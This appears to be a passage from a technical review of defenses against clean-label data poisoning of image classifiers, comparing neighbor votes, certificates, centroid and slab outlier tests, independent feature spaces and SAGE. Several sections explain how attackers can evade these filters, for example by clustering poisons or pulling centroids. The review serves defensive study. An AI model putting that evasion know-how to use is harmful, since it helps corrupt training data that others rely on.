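Gradient-matching poisons often don't sit near the target in representation space, so most of a poisoned frog's neighbors may be ordinary frogs. In the calculation, the group that shares the poison's label then has close to *N* members instead of *n*. Other labels can't outvote that group unless *k* is at least about 2*N*, and a *k* that large removes the clean frogs too. This fits the comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which Deep k-NN barely weakened gradient matching.

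A collision can also be incomplete. With a small perturbation budget, the search may leave a poison halfway between its base image and the target, where its neighbors include points from both classes. Such a poison can pass the test, and it may still contribute to the attack if there are enough like it.

### Attackers who know about the test

None of the attacks described so far was designed to account for the vote. An attacker who knows that the victim uses Deep k-NN can either surround the target with more poisons or find poisons that remain among images with their own label and still cause the error.

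The first option, using more poisons, works when *k* is fixed and small. At *k* = 8, going from five poisons to ten raised the success of Bullseye Polytope from 1.3% to 31.3%. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that an attacker could go further by placing extra poisons close to the existing ones, so that more of each poison's neighbors share its label, but they did not test this. If the defender sets *k* to the class size, the attacker would need more than *k*/2 poisons, as long as the true class is of normal size and lies around the target.

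Coordinated poisons can evade a related filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear classifiers protected by several outlier filters, one of which removed any point too far from its fifth-nearest neighbor. Poisons concentrated in a few places passed this filter because each had other poisons close by. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% despite the filters.

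That filter measured distance without using labels. The attack was meant to lower overall accuracy instead of changing one prediction, and its poisons didn't have to look correctly labeled to a person. The result still shows why it is risky to judge a neighbor test only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker can place bad points close together, so a defense can't assume they are scattered, as it could with random errors.

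If poisons form a tight group, a change in their neighbors' majority label as more neighbors are counted may expose them. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that places many poisons near the center of another class to lower a model's overall accuracy. One of their defenses takes a vote among each point's nearest neighbors, repeats it with twice as many neighbors, and removes the point if the winner changes. For a poison in a dense group, other poisons win the first vote, and the clean images around them win the second. For example, if ten poisons labeled "ship" sit together surrounded only by frogs, each poison's neighbors would vote 9–1 for ship at *k* = 10 and 11–9 for frog at *k* = 20.

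Comparing a point's label with its neighbors' labels also removes clean points near a class boundary, and its precision was lower than that of the other three defenses Gulciftci and Gursoy tried. A simpler test, which removed points that were unusually close to their neighbors, caught every poison and removed no clean data. But this attack makes poisons by blending several clean images, which puts the poisons unusually close together, so the result may not carry over to feature collisions. Neither defense was tested against an attacker who knew about it.

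Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, gave an attacker the defender's feature extractor and scoring code. The backdoor attack switched only labels, and the attacker had to choose images whose new labels would not look suspicious. One defense scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbors with a different label. The other compared the image with the average of each class.

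When the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, they could change only five labels while staying below the neighbor score's limit, compared with 579 for the class-average test at the same level of stealth. A dog relabeled "cat" can pass the neighbor test only if it already lies among cats, and few dogs do. The neighbor test also caught 58.5% of the changes chosen to evade the class-average test, which caught only 1.4% of them.

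Having to avoid a test reduced the attack's success more than filtering did. An attacker who ignored both tests and faced no defense succeeded 95% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the success rate was about 14% for an attacker who avoided the neighbor test and 24% for one who avoided the class-average test. Filtering accounted for only four or five points of the drop in each case.

This is the most direct evidence about an attacker who targets a neighbor vote, but it concerns wrong labels on unaltered images. The attacker could choose which labels to change but couldn't move images in feature space the way a clean-label attacker does. Dey and Islam also describe their attacker as weaker than a real one might be, because it doesn't redesign the whole attack around the test. So the five label changes don't indicate how many correctly labeled poisons could pass.

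The evidence shows that larger groups of clean-label poisons defeat a vote with a small *k*. An attacker could plausibly build the vote into the search for poisons, but this has not been demonstrated. The attacker would face conflicting requirements, at least when the extractor is frozen. A poison that collides with the target has to lie among images of the target's true class, but to pass the vote it needs enough neighbors with its own label. Convex Polytope showed that poisons don't have to lie right next to the target, so these requirements may not always conflict.

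### What a certificate guarantees

Experiments cover only the attacks that someone has tried, whereas a *certificate* proves that no attack of a given size can change a particular prediction. Jia and colleagues derive one for the nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new image by a vote among its *k* nearest training images. This classifier uses the same kind of vote as Deep k-NN, but it predicts labels directly and trains no network on the result.

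Suppose that label *a* wins the vote with *s*_a votes and label *b* comes second with *s*_b. One poison can do two things at most: push an image with label *a* out of the neighborhood, and take its place with label *b*. The lead then shrinks by two. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of poisons *e* satisfies

*e* ≤ ⌈(*s*_a − *s*_b)/2⌉ − 1

where the half brackets mean rounding up. The full theorem allows one more poison in some cases, depending on how the classifier breaks ties.

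If *k* is 5,000 and an image gets 3,000 votes for "airplane" and 1,200 for "bird", the lead is 1,800 and the prediction is safe against up to 899 poisons. A unanimous vote raises that limit to 2,499. The attacker may alter, add or remove training images and give them any labels, so the guarantee covers collisions, gradient matching, mislabeled images and future attacks.

Other certified methods train many classifiers on different parts of the data and let them vote. A single poisoned image can corrupt several of those votes, but only one in a nearest-neighbor vote. In tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues could guarantee more correct predictions than two such methods could. They also found that a small *k* gave higher accuracy when there was no attack, but the guaranteed accuracy fell faster as the number of poisons grew.

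A variant that counts all training images within a fixed radius can improve the guarantee further by considering test images in groups. For example, an attacker with three poisons may be able to change either of two predictions but not both. Proving such limits raised the guaranteed accuracy on MNIST by 15.1% for 1,000 poisons.

### How the certificate relates to Deep k-NN

The earlier calculation of *k* is a special case of this theorem. Suppose that, without the other poisons, all *k* neighbors of a poison would be frogs. The lead is then *k*. If *k* = 9, then by the theorem four poisons cannot change the result, so in a group of five poisons, each has four others around it and will lose its vote.

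The theorem can also bound how much clean data an attacker can make the filter remove. If 40 of a clean frog's 50 nearest neighbors are frogs and the other 10 are birds, the lead is 30, and 14 poisons cannot make the test discard that frog.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the test will find a poison. Under the theorem, a small number of poisons can't change the vote at a given place, but the attacker chooses the place. A poisoned frog that lies among frogs passes the vote whether or not other poisons are present. It may still harm the network trained on the filtered data, as gradient-matching poisons can. The certificate doesn't cover that network, because it applies only to predictions that come directly from the vote.

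A victim who uses a frozen extractor could avoid this gap by replacing the last layer with a nearest-neighbor vote. Suppose that ten poisoned ships surround a frog target and all other images nearby are clean frogs. Fitting the poisons' labels may force a linear layer to classify the target as a ship. A vote among 21 neighbors gives at most ten votes to "ship" and at least 11 to "frog". However, the nearest-neighbor classifier has to store the training images' features and search them for every prediction, and its accuracy depends entirely on how well the extractor separates the classes.

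The guarantee also assumes that the poisons have not affected the extractor. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues used a fixed formula that describes the directions of edges in an image, instead of learned features. In a separate test they used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions, which they had to assume was not poisoned. Its features raised the guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 43.0% for 500 poisons. Better features make the vote more one-sided, but the proof does not cover the data used to train the extractor, which is where the poisoning would happen for someone who trains from scratch on untrusted images.

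A failed certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists, because the lead may be too small for the proof. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, address this by also searching for changes to the training data that would alter the prediction. Their method could determine whether the prediction was safe for most of the test inputs they tried.

Small datasets limit the certificate more severely, because a vote among *k* neighbors can never withstand more than about *k*/2 poisons. With five images per class and *k* = 5, even a unanimous vote withstands only two poisons. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) designed the classifier *FCert* for this situation. For each class, it measures the distance from a new image to every training image in that class, discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts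 the class with the smallest average.

With five images per class and two distances discarded at each end, only the middle distance counts. An attacker who controls two of the five images can make those two distances as small or as large as they like, but the middle value must still lie within the range of the three clean ones. The prediction is safe if the true class remains closest even after the worst shift the attacker can cause. Wang and colleagues found that this method gave stronger guarantees than the nearest-neighbor vote when there were few images per class. The method protects against poisoning of the few labeled images, and like the nearest-neighbor certificate, it takes the extractor as given.

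## Can a poison be found as an outlier within its own class?

A neighbor vote compares an image with images from every class. Simpler tests look only at images with the same label, estimate what is normal for them, and remove those that deviate most. A poisoned frog image whose feature vector lies among the airplanes should be unusual for a frog. Whether such a test finds it depends on how the test measures deviation and how many images the defender is willing to discard.

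### Three measures of deviation

The *centroid* of a class is the average of its feature vectors, written μ. The centroid test scores each frog image by its distance from the frogs' centroid:

‖*h*(*x*) − μ_frog‖

The defender then removes a fixed share of each class, starting with the highest scores.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, combined this test with a second one, the slab test, which measures deviation only along the line between two centroids:

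|(*h*(*x*) − μ_frog)·(μ_frog − μ_airplane)|

The images that pass lie between two parallel flat surfaces, which gives the test its name. The test still ranks frogs only against other frogs, but it needs the airplanes' centroid to set the direction along which it ranks them.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the class instead of measuring from a single center. In the version Peri and colleagues used, an image scores well if it is similar to other images of its class, and similarity falls off quickly with distance. A parameter ν, which they set to 0.01, controls roughly what share of the class may fall outside the boundary. The boundary can take almost any shape and enclose several separate groups.

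### Distance without direction

The centroid test measures how far an image is from its class's centroid, but not whether it is displaced toward another class. In an invented example, the feature space has two dimensions, the frogs' centroid is at (0, 0) and the airplanes' is at (10, 0).

| Image labeled "frog" | Position | Distance from centroid | Slab score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frog | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 10 |
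| Frog on sand | (1, 8) | 8.1 | 10 |
| Frog seen from below | (−2, −7) | 7.3 | 20 |
| Poison | (6, 1) | 6.1 | 60 |

If the defender removes two images, the centroid test discards the two odd but clean frogs and keeps the poison. The slab test ignores the vertical direction, in which frogs naturally vary, and ranks the poison first.

The difference grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose that each of *D* features varies independently among clean frogs, following a bell curve with variance *s*². The squared distance of a clean frog from the centroid is *Ds*² on average, with a standard deviation of *s*²√(2*D*). Shifting an image by *d* toward the airplanes adds *d*² on average. With 200 features, about as many as in the small network of the original frog attack, the standard deviation is 20*s*², and a shift of 5*s* adds only 25*s*². Roughly one clean frog in nine would lie farther from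 the centroid than a typical poison. The same poison is five standard deviations out along the line to the airplanes, farther than almost any clean frog. Real features vary together, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller and the centroid test works better than this calculation suggests.

For a complete collision, the slab score has a known minimum. A feature vector is closer to the airplanes' centroid than to the frogs' exactly when

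(*h*(*x*) − μ_frog)·(μ_airplane − μ_frog) > ½‖μ_airplane − μ_frog‖²

A poison that lands on such a target therefore has a slab score above half the squared distance between the centroids, which is 50 in the example. A clean frog can score that high only if it also lies on the airplanes' side or equally far out on the opposite side.

The slab test is harder to use with many classes. A defender screening CIFAR-10 doesn't know that the target is an airplane, so they need nine slabs for the frogs, one for each other class. If each slab removed a different 1% of the frogs, the total loss would be 9%. The test can also miss a poison if its target is an unusual airplane far from the line between the centroids, because the poison may then move mostly perpendicular to that line. Peri and colleagues did not include the slab test in their experiments, so the case for using it against collisions is based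 on geometric reasoning.

### Half of one attack's poisons, nearly all of another's

Peri and colleagues ran the centroid test and the one-class SVM on the same poisons as their neighbor-label test, which found all but one. The last row in each half of the table shows the results of a control in which they deleted images at random.

| Attack and test | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
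|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision: centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Feature collision: one-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% |
| Feature collision: random | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Convex Polytope: centroid | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |
| Convex Polytope: one-class SVM | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
| Convex Polytope: random | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% |

The centroid test's 49% recall on collisions is high given how few images it removed. Each set had 50 poisons in a class of about 5,000, and the test removed 1% of the class, or about 50 images. About 25 of those were poisons, whereas removing 1% at random would catch 0.5 on average. Removing 50 images could find all 50 poisons only if every poison was farther from the centroid than every clean image.

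In the polytope test, the loss of clean data implies that the defender removed 10% of each class, or five of 50 images, which again equals the number of poisons. The number removed therefore can't explain why one result was so much better. Peri and colleagues called the contrast surprising and did not explain it.

A likely explanation, inferred from the reported numbers, is class size. In the collision test, about 25 of the 5,000 clean images (0.5%) lay beyond the cutoff, as did about half of the poisons. If a poison exactly at this cutoff were in a class with 45 clean images instead, the chance that none of them would lie farther out would be 0.995⁴⁵, or about 80%. The same poisons would therefore have been much easier to find in a small class, because it has fewer extreme images. Better networks probably helped too. The networks in the polytope test classified about 94% of test images correctly,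 compared with 75% for the network in the collision test, and a more accurate network usually clusters the images of each class more tightly.

The one-class SVM did poorly against both attacks and stopped slightly fewer polytope attacks than random deletion did. Its flexible boundary may be the reason. Poisons that lie near one another raise each other's scores, so the boundary can enclose them as if they were a small natural group within the class. Peri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

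### When poisons shift the average

Aghakhani and colleagues ran the centroid test against Bullseye Polytope, again with 50 images per class. The table shows how many poisons the test removed on average and how often the attack still worked.

| Share of each class removed | 5 poisons: removed | 5 poisons: attack success | 10 poisons: removed | 10 poisons: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.5% | – | 57.8% |
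| 2% | 1.0 | 35.0% | 1.0 | 55.0% |
| 6% | 3.0 | 17.3% | 3.0 | 49.5% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 0.3% | 5.0 | 37.5% |
| 14% | 5.0 | 0% | 7.0 | 22.3% |
| 18% | 5.0 | 0% | 9.0 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 5.0 | 0.5% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

Removing 10% of a class means removing five images. With ten poisons, all five ships removed at 10% were poisons, as were practically all nine removed at 18%. In these small classes, the poisons were the images farthest from the centroid, and the test missed some only because the defender removed too few images.

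Removing more images discards many clean ones, because the defender doesn't know the base class and has to remove the same share of every class. When the attack used ten poisons, the defender had to delete 90 of 500 images, 81 of them clean, to nearly stop it. The neighbor-label test stopped it by deleting about 31 images. In the full CIFAR-10 training set, 500 poisons make up a tenth of their class, so even with a perfect ranking, the defender would have to remove 10% of every class, or 5,000 images, to remove them all.

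With 25 poisons, using the test to remove 40% of the data lowered attack success only from 75% to 70%. This is partly because 40% of a class of 50 is 20 images, so at least five poisons remain. Aghakhani and colleagues add that the remaining poisons have more influence on training once many clean images are gone.

The ranking probably failed too, because the poisons also count toward the centroid. If their average lies a distance *d* from the clean average, five poisons out of 50 leave the centroid 0.1*d* from the clean average and 0.9*d* from theirs, so the poisons stand out. With 25 out of 50, both distances are 0.5*d*, and distance from the centroid no longer separates the two groups. Removing 20 ships at random would leave about 15 poisons, which fits the 70% success rate better than the five that would remain if all 20 were poisons. Five poisons had succeeded only 42.5% of the time,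 although that dataset still had all its clean images.

### Attackers who design around the limits

Steinhardt and colleagues studied how much damage an attacker could do to a linear classifier protected by both the centroid and slab tests. Their attacker can give the added points any label and aims to raise the overall error rate. They tested attacks on handwritten ones and sevens and on neural-network features of dogs and fish. When the defender knew the true centroids, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset, even when the number of added points was 30% of the number of clean ones. They also calculated approximate upper limits on the error any attack could cause, which were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish.

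A real defender has to compute the centroids from data that may contain poisons. When the centroids were computed this way and the attacker added 30% poisons, the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on the dogs and fish. The attacker placed almost all the poisons in one spot, which moved a centroid and so rotated the line along which the slab test measures. The tests still worked when the attacker added 5% or less. A defender could also compute the centroids from an initial clean dataset that the attacker can't alter, as *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes.

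But a low overall error rate doesn't protect a particular target. Misclassifying one airplane in a test set of 10,000 images raises the error by only 0.01 percentage points, so an error limit of 7% or 10% doesn't rule it out.

Koh and colleagues extended this work to five tests, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. Besides the centroid test, the slab test and the neighbor-distance test, they used these two:

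- The loss test trains a model on all the data and removes the points it fits worst.
- The subspace test finds a small set of directions that capture most of the variation in the data, then removes the points that lie farthest outside them.

Koh and colleagues designed each attack to pass all five tests, then ran the tests one at a time. Concentrating the poisons in a few places, which defeats the neighbor-distance test, also helps against the loss and subspace tests, because training strongly favors fitting the group and the subspace tilts toward it. They also proved that this concentration does not limit the attacker when the classifier is linear with two classes and the set of allowed positions is fixed and convex. Repeated copies of at most two points, one per class, can then produce any classifier that the same number of scattered poisons could.

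The centroid and slab tests are harder to shift with a few poisons, so the attacker treats them as constraints and searches for the most harmful points they allow. With 3% of the data poisoned, these attacks raised the error on movie reviews from 12% to 29%, a somewhat smaller increase than for spam. The error on dogs and fish rose from 1% to 8%, and the error on ones and sevens hardly changed. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are easier to attack because they have more dimensions and their classes overlap more.

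The experiments also suggest that the centroid test is essential, because without it an attacker can place points arbitrarily far away. The slab test reduced the damage by a few percentage points. With 1% poison, for example, it lowered the error on dogs and fish from 8% to 5%. The neighbor-distance and subspace tests added almost nothing.

A clean-label attacker has much less freedom than the attacker in these experiments, who chose the labels and, for dogs and fish, could choose any feature vector without finding a photograph that produced it. The attacker in the experiments also knew the test set. Koh and colleagues point out that a human expert might reject the labels on their poisons, while clean-label poisons can satisfy an expert and still be statistical outliers. Their results show that an attacker who plans for these tests can defeat them, but they don't show that an attacker limited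 to small pixel changes has enough control to do so.

The geometry suggests that an attacker who surrounds a target with poisons would find it particularly hard to evade the centroid and slab tests. The centroid test accepts points inside a ball, and the slab test accepts points between two flat surfaces. Both regions are convex, so if all the poisons pass a test, every point in their convex hull passes too. A target that would fail the test if it carried the base-class label therefore cannot lie in that hull, so the attack loses its geometric guarantee.

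This restriction is probably mild for the centroid test, since in a high-dimensional space a ball that contains most frogs may also contain many airplanes. The slab test should restrict the attacker more, if the defender measures along the right line. The attacker could still choose a target close to the base class or use an attack that doesn't enclose the target. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that the attacker could also add enough poisons to pull the centroid toward the poisons, but they did not test an attacker who knew about the centroid test.

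### Distance-based proposals from 2026

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that resembles the slab test. The model sorts safety messages between vehicles into benign and malicious, and the attacker gives some benign messages the extreme values typical of malicious ones. The score is a message's squared distance from the benign average minus its squared distance from the malicious average, after scaling each feature by its spread. If both classes have the same spread, the score measures position along a line between the two averages. Unlike the slab score, it keeps track of direction.

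The full defense kept attack success low without reducing accuracy, but it combined the distance score with four others, and Sagduyu and colleagues did not test the distance score alone. Each message has at most 22 features, and the attacker makes the same changes to messages at test time, so the result adds little evidence about triggerless image poisons.

*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) reports 99% precision and 95% recall on Bullseye Polytope poisons in CIFAR-10. Its method looks for training images whose feature vectors lie close to a target that the model has already misclassified, so it is a way to investigate a known attack. So is the earlier method in *Poison Forensics* (2021), which groups training images by their effect on the model's weights. Someone screening data before training doesn't know the target, so they can't measure distances from it.

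## Does another feature space, or a few verified examples, help?

Outlier tests and neighbor votes both depend on the network that supplies the feature vectors, and the defender chooses that network. An independent network, which never trained on the suspect data, helps a label check catch clean-label poisons only if the attacker's pixel changes affect it the same way they affect the network the attacker used. If they do, it places a poisoned frog among the airplanes, where the label "frog" stands out. If the changes have little effect, it places the poisoned frog among the other frogs, and the label matches its neighbors.

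The feature spaces of most other networks don't help. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes feature collisions as brittle when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture and training settings. Bullseye Polytope usually fails when the weights differ, even if the architecture is the same. In a network where the attack fails, the poisons probably still lie near their own class, so a label check in that network's feature space would find few of them.

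A victim who trains only a last layer on a frozen extractor can avoid the dilemma by screening with that extractor, because a collision that does harm in its feature space is also visible there. Victims who train from scratch have no such extractor, and their finished network has already fitted the poisons' labels. Gradient matching also works against them without a collision.

The dilemma applies only to tests that compare an image with its label. An alteration might leave a trace, such as an unusual texture, that appears in a network's features without moving the image into another class. A defender who already has a few known poisons could search for similar images.

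### Features that never saw the labels

In October 2026, Dey and Islam measured how much the choice of network matters when labels are wrong. The attack they studied changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels and leaves the images unchanged. The wrong labels alone are enough to make a network respond to a trigger that appears in no training image.

They ran their neighbor-label and class-average tests on features from three networks: one trained on the poisoned labels, the same network trained on correct labels, and DINOv2, a public image network trained on web images without labels. When computing the class averages, they left out the most distant fifth of each class.

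The table gives average precision. It is calculated by sorting the images from most to least suspicious, finding the share of poisons among the images up to and including each poison, and averaging those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.03 here. In each cell, the first number is for an attack that turns trucks into deer, and the second is for one that turns dogs into cats.

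| Test | Trained on poisoned labels | Trained on correct labels | DINOv2, smaller | DINOv2, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors' labels | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.52 |
| Class averages | 0.27 / 0.04 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.87 |

Switching from the poisoned network to the smaller DINOv2 raised the class-average test's score by about 0.7 for both attacks. The second column shows why, since ordinary supervised features work extremely well for this task until the network has to fit the wrong labels. That column is only a control, because a defender with correct labels would not need the test.

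The better ranking also protected the retrained model. When Dey and Islam removed about 6% of the data using the class-average test on DINOv2 features, attack success fell from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks and from 94.7% to 24.3% for dogs. To catch 90% of the poisoned trucks, this test would delete 69 clean images, compared with 8,555 for SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures that uses features from the poisoned network.

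These results may not carry over to clean-label poisons. The better a network recognizes animals, the more clearly a dog labeled "cat" stands out, but the less an altered frog labeled "frog" does, because its label is correct. Dey and Islam also counted how many images an attacker could relabel while at least half of their neighbors in DINOv2's space carried the new label. No truck could be relabeled "deer" under this condition, but 265 dogs could be relabeled "cat". A clean-label attacker doesn't need to find such images, because every poison passes as long as DINOv2 still places it among images of its own class.

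Changing the network did not help tests that ignore labels either. On the dog attack, activation clustering ranked a random poison above a random clean image of the same class 90% of the time with the poisoned network's features, but only 12% of the time with DINOv2's. The poisoned network had learned the trigger, which separated the poisons from the rest of the class. DINOv2 had not, so the clusters in its features were unrelated to the attack.

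DINOv2's features also suit this kind of picture well. A nearest-neighbor vote on them classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly, but Dey and Islam warn that the neighborhoods their tests rely on may not form for medical scans or satellite images.

DINOv2 could still reveal collisions in one case, when the victim's model builds on DINOv2 and the attacker made the poisons for it, because the features to check are those of the extractor under attack.

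### Reading every layer of the attacked network

De Gaspari and colleagues still use the network under attack, but their method summarizes each image with a *characteristic vector* that draws on layers throughout the network, not just the last one.

At each layer, an image produces *feature maps*, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one feature responds at each location. De Gaspari and colleagues form a characteristic vector from the mean and variance of every map at each of the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale the maps during training. A map with the values 0, 0, 4 and 4 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, while a map with four 2s has the same mean but a variance of 0. The characteristic vector therefore distinguishes the two maps, which an extractor that averages its final maps would treat alike.

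The same statistics, computed over all images with a given label, describe the class. The distance between an image *x* and a class *y* is then

*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σ_i γ_i [β *D*(*m*_i(*x*), *m*_i(*y*)) + (1 − β) *D*(*v*_i(*x*), *v*_i(*y*))]

where *m*_i and *v*_i are the lists of means and variances at layer *i*, and *D* is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. The weights γ_i set how much each layer counts, and β balances means against variances. If the closest class differs from the image's label, the defender removes the image.

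De Gaspari and colleagues tested this with frozen extractors that the attacker knew. The victim had 500 images for fine-tuning, 50 per class, and the attacker's budget was 70 poisons (14% of 500). The poisons were labeled "ship" and the targets were 30 frogs. The table shows averages over four network designs, counting only attacks that had succeeded without a defense. Training on clean data alone gave 89.6% accuracy.

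| Defense | Feature collision: attack success | Bullseye Polytope: attack success | Gradient matching: attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 2.9% | 55% | 66% | 65–85% |
| Deep k-NN | 8.4% | 66% | 48% | 87–89% |
| Characteristic vectors | 2.9% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 89.6% |

EPIC stopped every attack, but with the large accuracy loss described earlier. The results were similar when the extractor was trained on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes and a somewhat different mix of images. Characteristic vectors then left attack success at 0% to 4.4% and kept accuracy within half a point of the accuracy of a model trained on clean data.

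Seventy poisons are hard for a neighbor vote to handle, because the true class has only 50 clean images to outvote them. De Gaspari and colleagues found that Deep k-NN generally worked with fewer poisons. Having so many poisons is also a problem for spectral signatures, which assumes that poisons are a minority of their class.

Comparing distances to two classes tolerates this better. Suppose clean ships lie at 0 on a line, and frogs and all 70 poisons lie at 10. If the ship class contains 50 clean ships and the 70 poisons, its average is 5.8. A poison is then 4.2 from the ship average and 0 from the frog average, so the test removes it. A clean ship is 5.8 from the ship average and 10 from the frog average, so it stays. But a poison that has moved only to 7 passes, because it is 1.2 from the ship average and 3 from the frog average.

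De Gaspari and colleagues report that most of the poisons overlapping with clean ships failed to poison the model when it trained on them. They argue that any successful attack must push features toward the true class throughout the network. But with a frozen extractor, the victim trains only on the final features, so an attacker could try to keep the statistics of earlier layers close to those of ships. They did not test such an attacker, and all their results involve one pair of classes that look very different from each other.

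The experiment confirms that collisions are visible in a network they affect, and shows the same for gradient-matching poisons made for a frozen extractor. It does not show that either kind of poison would be visible in an unrelated network. The method also needs a pretrained extractor, which a victim who trains from scratch may not have.

### Searching for images that resemble known poisons

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in 2026, drops the label comparison. The defender first obtains a few images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, then removes training images that resemble the poisons more than the clean ones. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the verified set contained two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons from the base class. Many earlier methods use a larger verified set that contains only clean images. De-Pois, for example, uses 10,000 on CIFAR-10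 by default.

Twenty-two images are too few to train a classifier on, so Han and colleagues train only the feature extractor, using CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and shares no images with CIFAR-10. At each step they take 200 reference images, two per class, and predict the classes of 600 others from their similarity to the references. Training the network to predict accurately brings images of the same class closer together. The network also learns a scale τ, which sets how strongly the predictions favor the most similar references.

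The extractor and τ then stay fixed. With *P* for the verified poisons and *V* for all verified images, the score of a training image *x* is

*g*(*x*) = Σ_{j∈P} exp(τ · sim(*x*, *j*)) / Σ_{j∈V} exp(τ · sim(*x*, *j*))

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. SAGE removes *x* if the score is at least 0.5. Training the extractor takes about half an hour, and screening 50,000 images takes four minutes.

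Here is an invented candidate from the frog class, with τ = 13:

| Verified images | Similarity to the candidate | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 poisoned frogs | 0.8 | 32,860 | 65,719 |
| 2 clean frogs | 0.6 | 2,441 | 4,881 |
| 18 clean images of other classes | 0.1 | 3.7 | 66 |

The score is 65,719 / (65,719 + 4,881 + 66) = 0.93, so SAGE removes the image. An ordinary frog also resembles the poisoned frogs, since they are frogs too. If its similarity is 0.6 to the poisons, 0.7 to the clean frogs and 0.1 to the rest, it scores 0.21 and SAGE keeps it.

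The result depends heavily on τ. With τ at 3.5, the first candidate would score only 0.44 and stay in the data, because the 18 unrelated images would carry a third of the total weight. Han and colleagues report a learned τ of about 13 in one comparison of design choices and about 3.5 in another, for what appear to be the same settings, and don't explain the difference.

### Results on triggerless attacks

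Han and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images and ran 20 trials for each attack at budgets of ε = 8, 16 and 22. The victim trained a last layer for feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, and trained from scratch for gradient matching. For Meta-Sift, they deleted the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. The table shows the range of averages over the three budgets.

| Attack and defense | Poisons removed, of 500 | All images removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
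|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature collision**, none | 0 | 0 | 15–35% | 95% |
| SAGE | 490–497 | 769–995 | 0% | 93–94% |
| Deep k-NN | 34–115 | 221–303 | 0–10% | 94–95% |
| Meta-Sift | 30–42 | 1,000 | 15–35% | 92–93% |
| EPIC | 374–454 | 9,190–9,196 | 0% | 95% |
| **Bullseye Polytope**, none | 0 | 0 | 95–100% | 95% |
| SAGE | 496–500 | 832–858 | 0% | 94% |
| Deep k-NN | 65–219 | 252–406 | 0–20% | 94–95% |
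| Meta-Sift | 70–105 | 1,000 | 25–40% | 92–93% |
| EPIC | 427–481 | 9,237–9,290 | 0–15% | 95% |
| **Gradient matching**, none | 0 | 0 | 75–100% | 95% |
| SAGE | 480–496 | 827–897 | 0–5% | 90% |
| Deep k-NN | 19–56 | 205–242 | 5–10% | 90% |
| Meta-Sift | 24–59 | 1,000 | 20–60% | 88–90% |
| EPIC | 57–60 | 19,405–20,174 | 5–10% | 88% |

SAGE found at least 96% of the poisons on average in every setting, but also removed about 270 to 510 clean images. EPIC also found most collision and polytope poisons when the extractor was frozen, but deleted 18% of the data. Against gradient matching, it deleted about 40% of the data and found few poisons.

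The attack success rates separate the methods less clearly than the removal counts do. With 20 trials, each successful attack changes the rate by five points, and even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. SAGE clearly finds more poisons than Deep k-NN, but it is much less certain that it prevents more attacks.

Natural differences between frogs also affect how similar their features are, so it is surprising that two examples are enough. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient-matching poisons lie about as far from their class average as clean images do. Both findings can be true if the poisons share a small shift that distance from the average doesn't capture. Han and colleagues don't show what the poisons have in common in SAGE's feature space, and these results come from a single study.

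### Why success can fall while most poisons remain

Deep k-NN left more than half of the poisons in place in every setting, yet no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time afterward. This may be partly because attacks fail unless most of their poisons remain. For Bullseye Polytope with a frozen extractor, Yang and colleagues estimate that about 90% must remain, or 450 of 500. Deep k-NN left about 435 at ε = 8.

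Meta-Sift's results on Bullseye Polytope fit this explanation. At ε = 8, Meta-Sift and Deep k-NN removed similar numbers of poisons (70 and 65), and the attack then succeeded at similar rates (25% and 20%). At ε = 22, Deep k-NN removed more poisons than Meta-Sift (219 versus 105), and the attack succeeded less often after it (10% versus 40%).

Gradient matching doesn't follow this pattern. At ε = 22, Deep k-NN removed 56 of its poisons and Meta-Sift removed 59, yet attack success was 5% after Deep k-NN and 60% after Meta-Sift. Perhaps Deep k-NN happened to remove the few dozen effective poisons, but nobody has checked. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Deep k-NN barely weakened gradient matching, which suggests that it doesn't reliably find the effective poisons.

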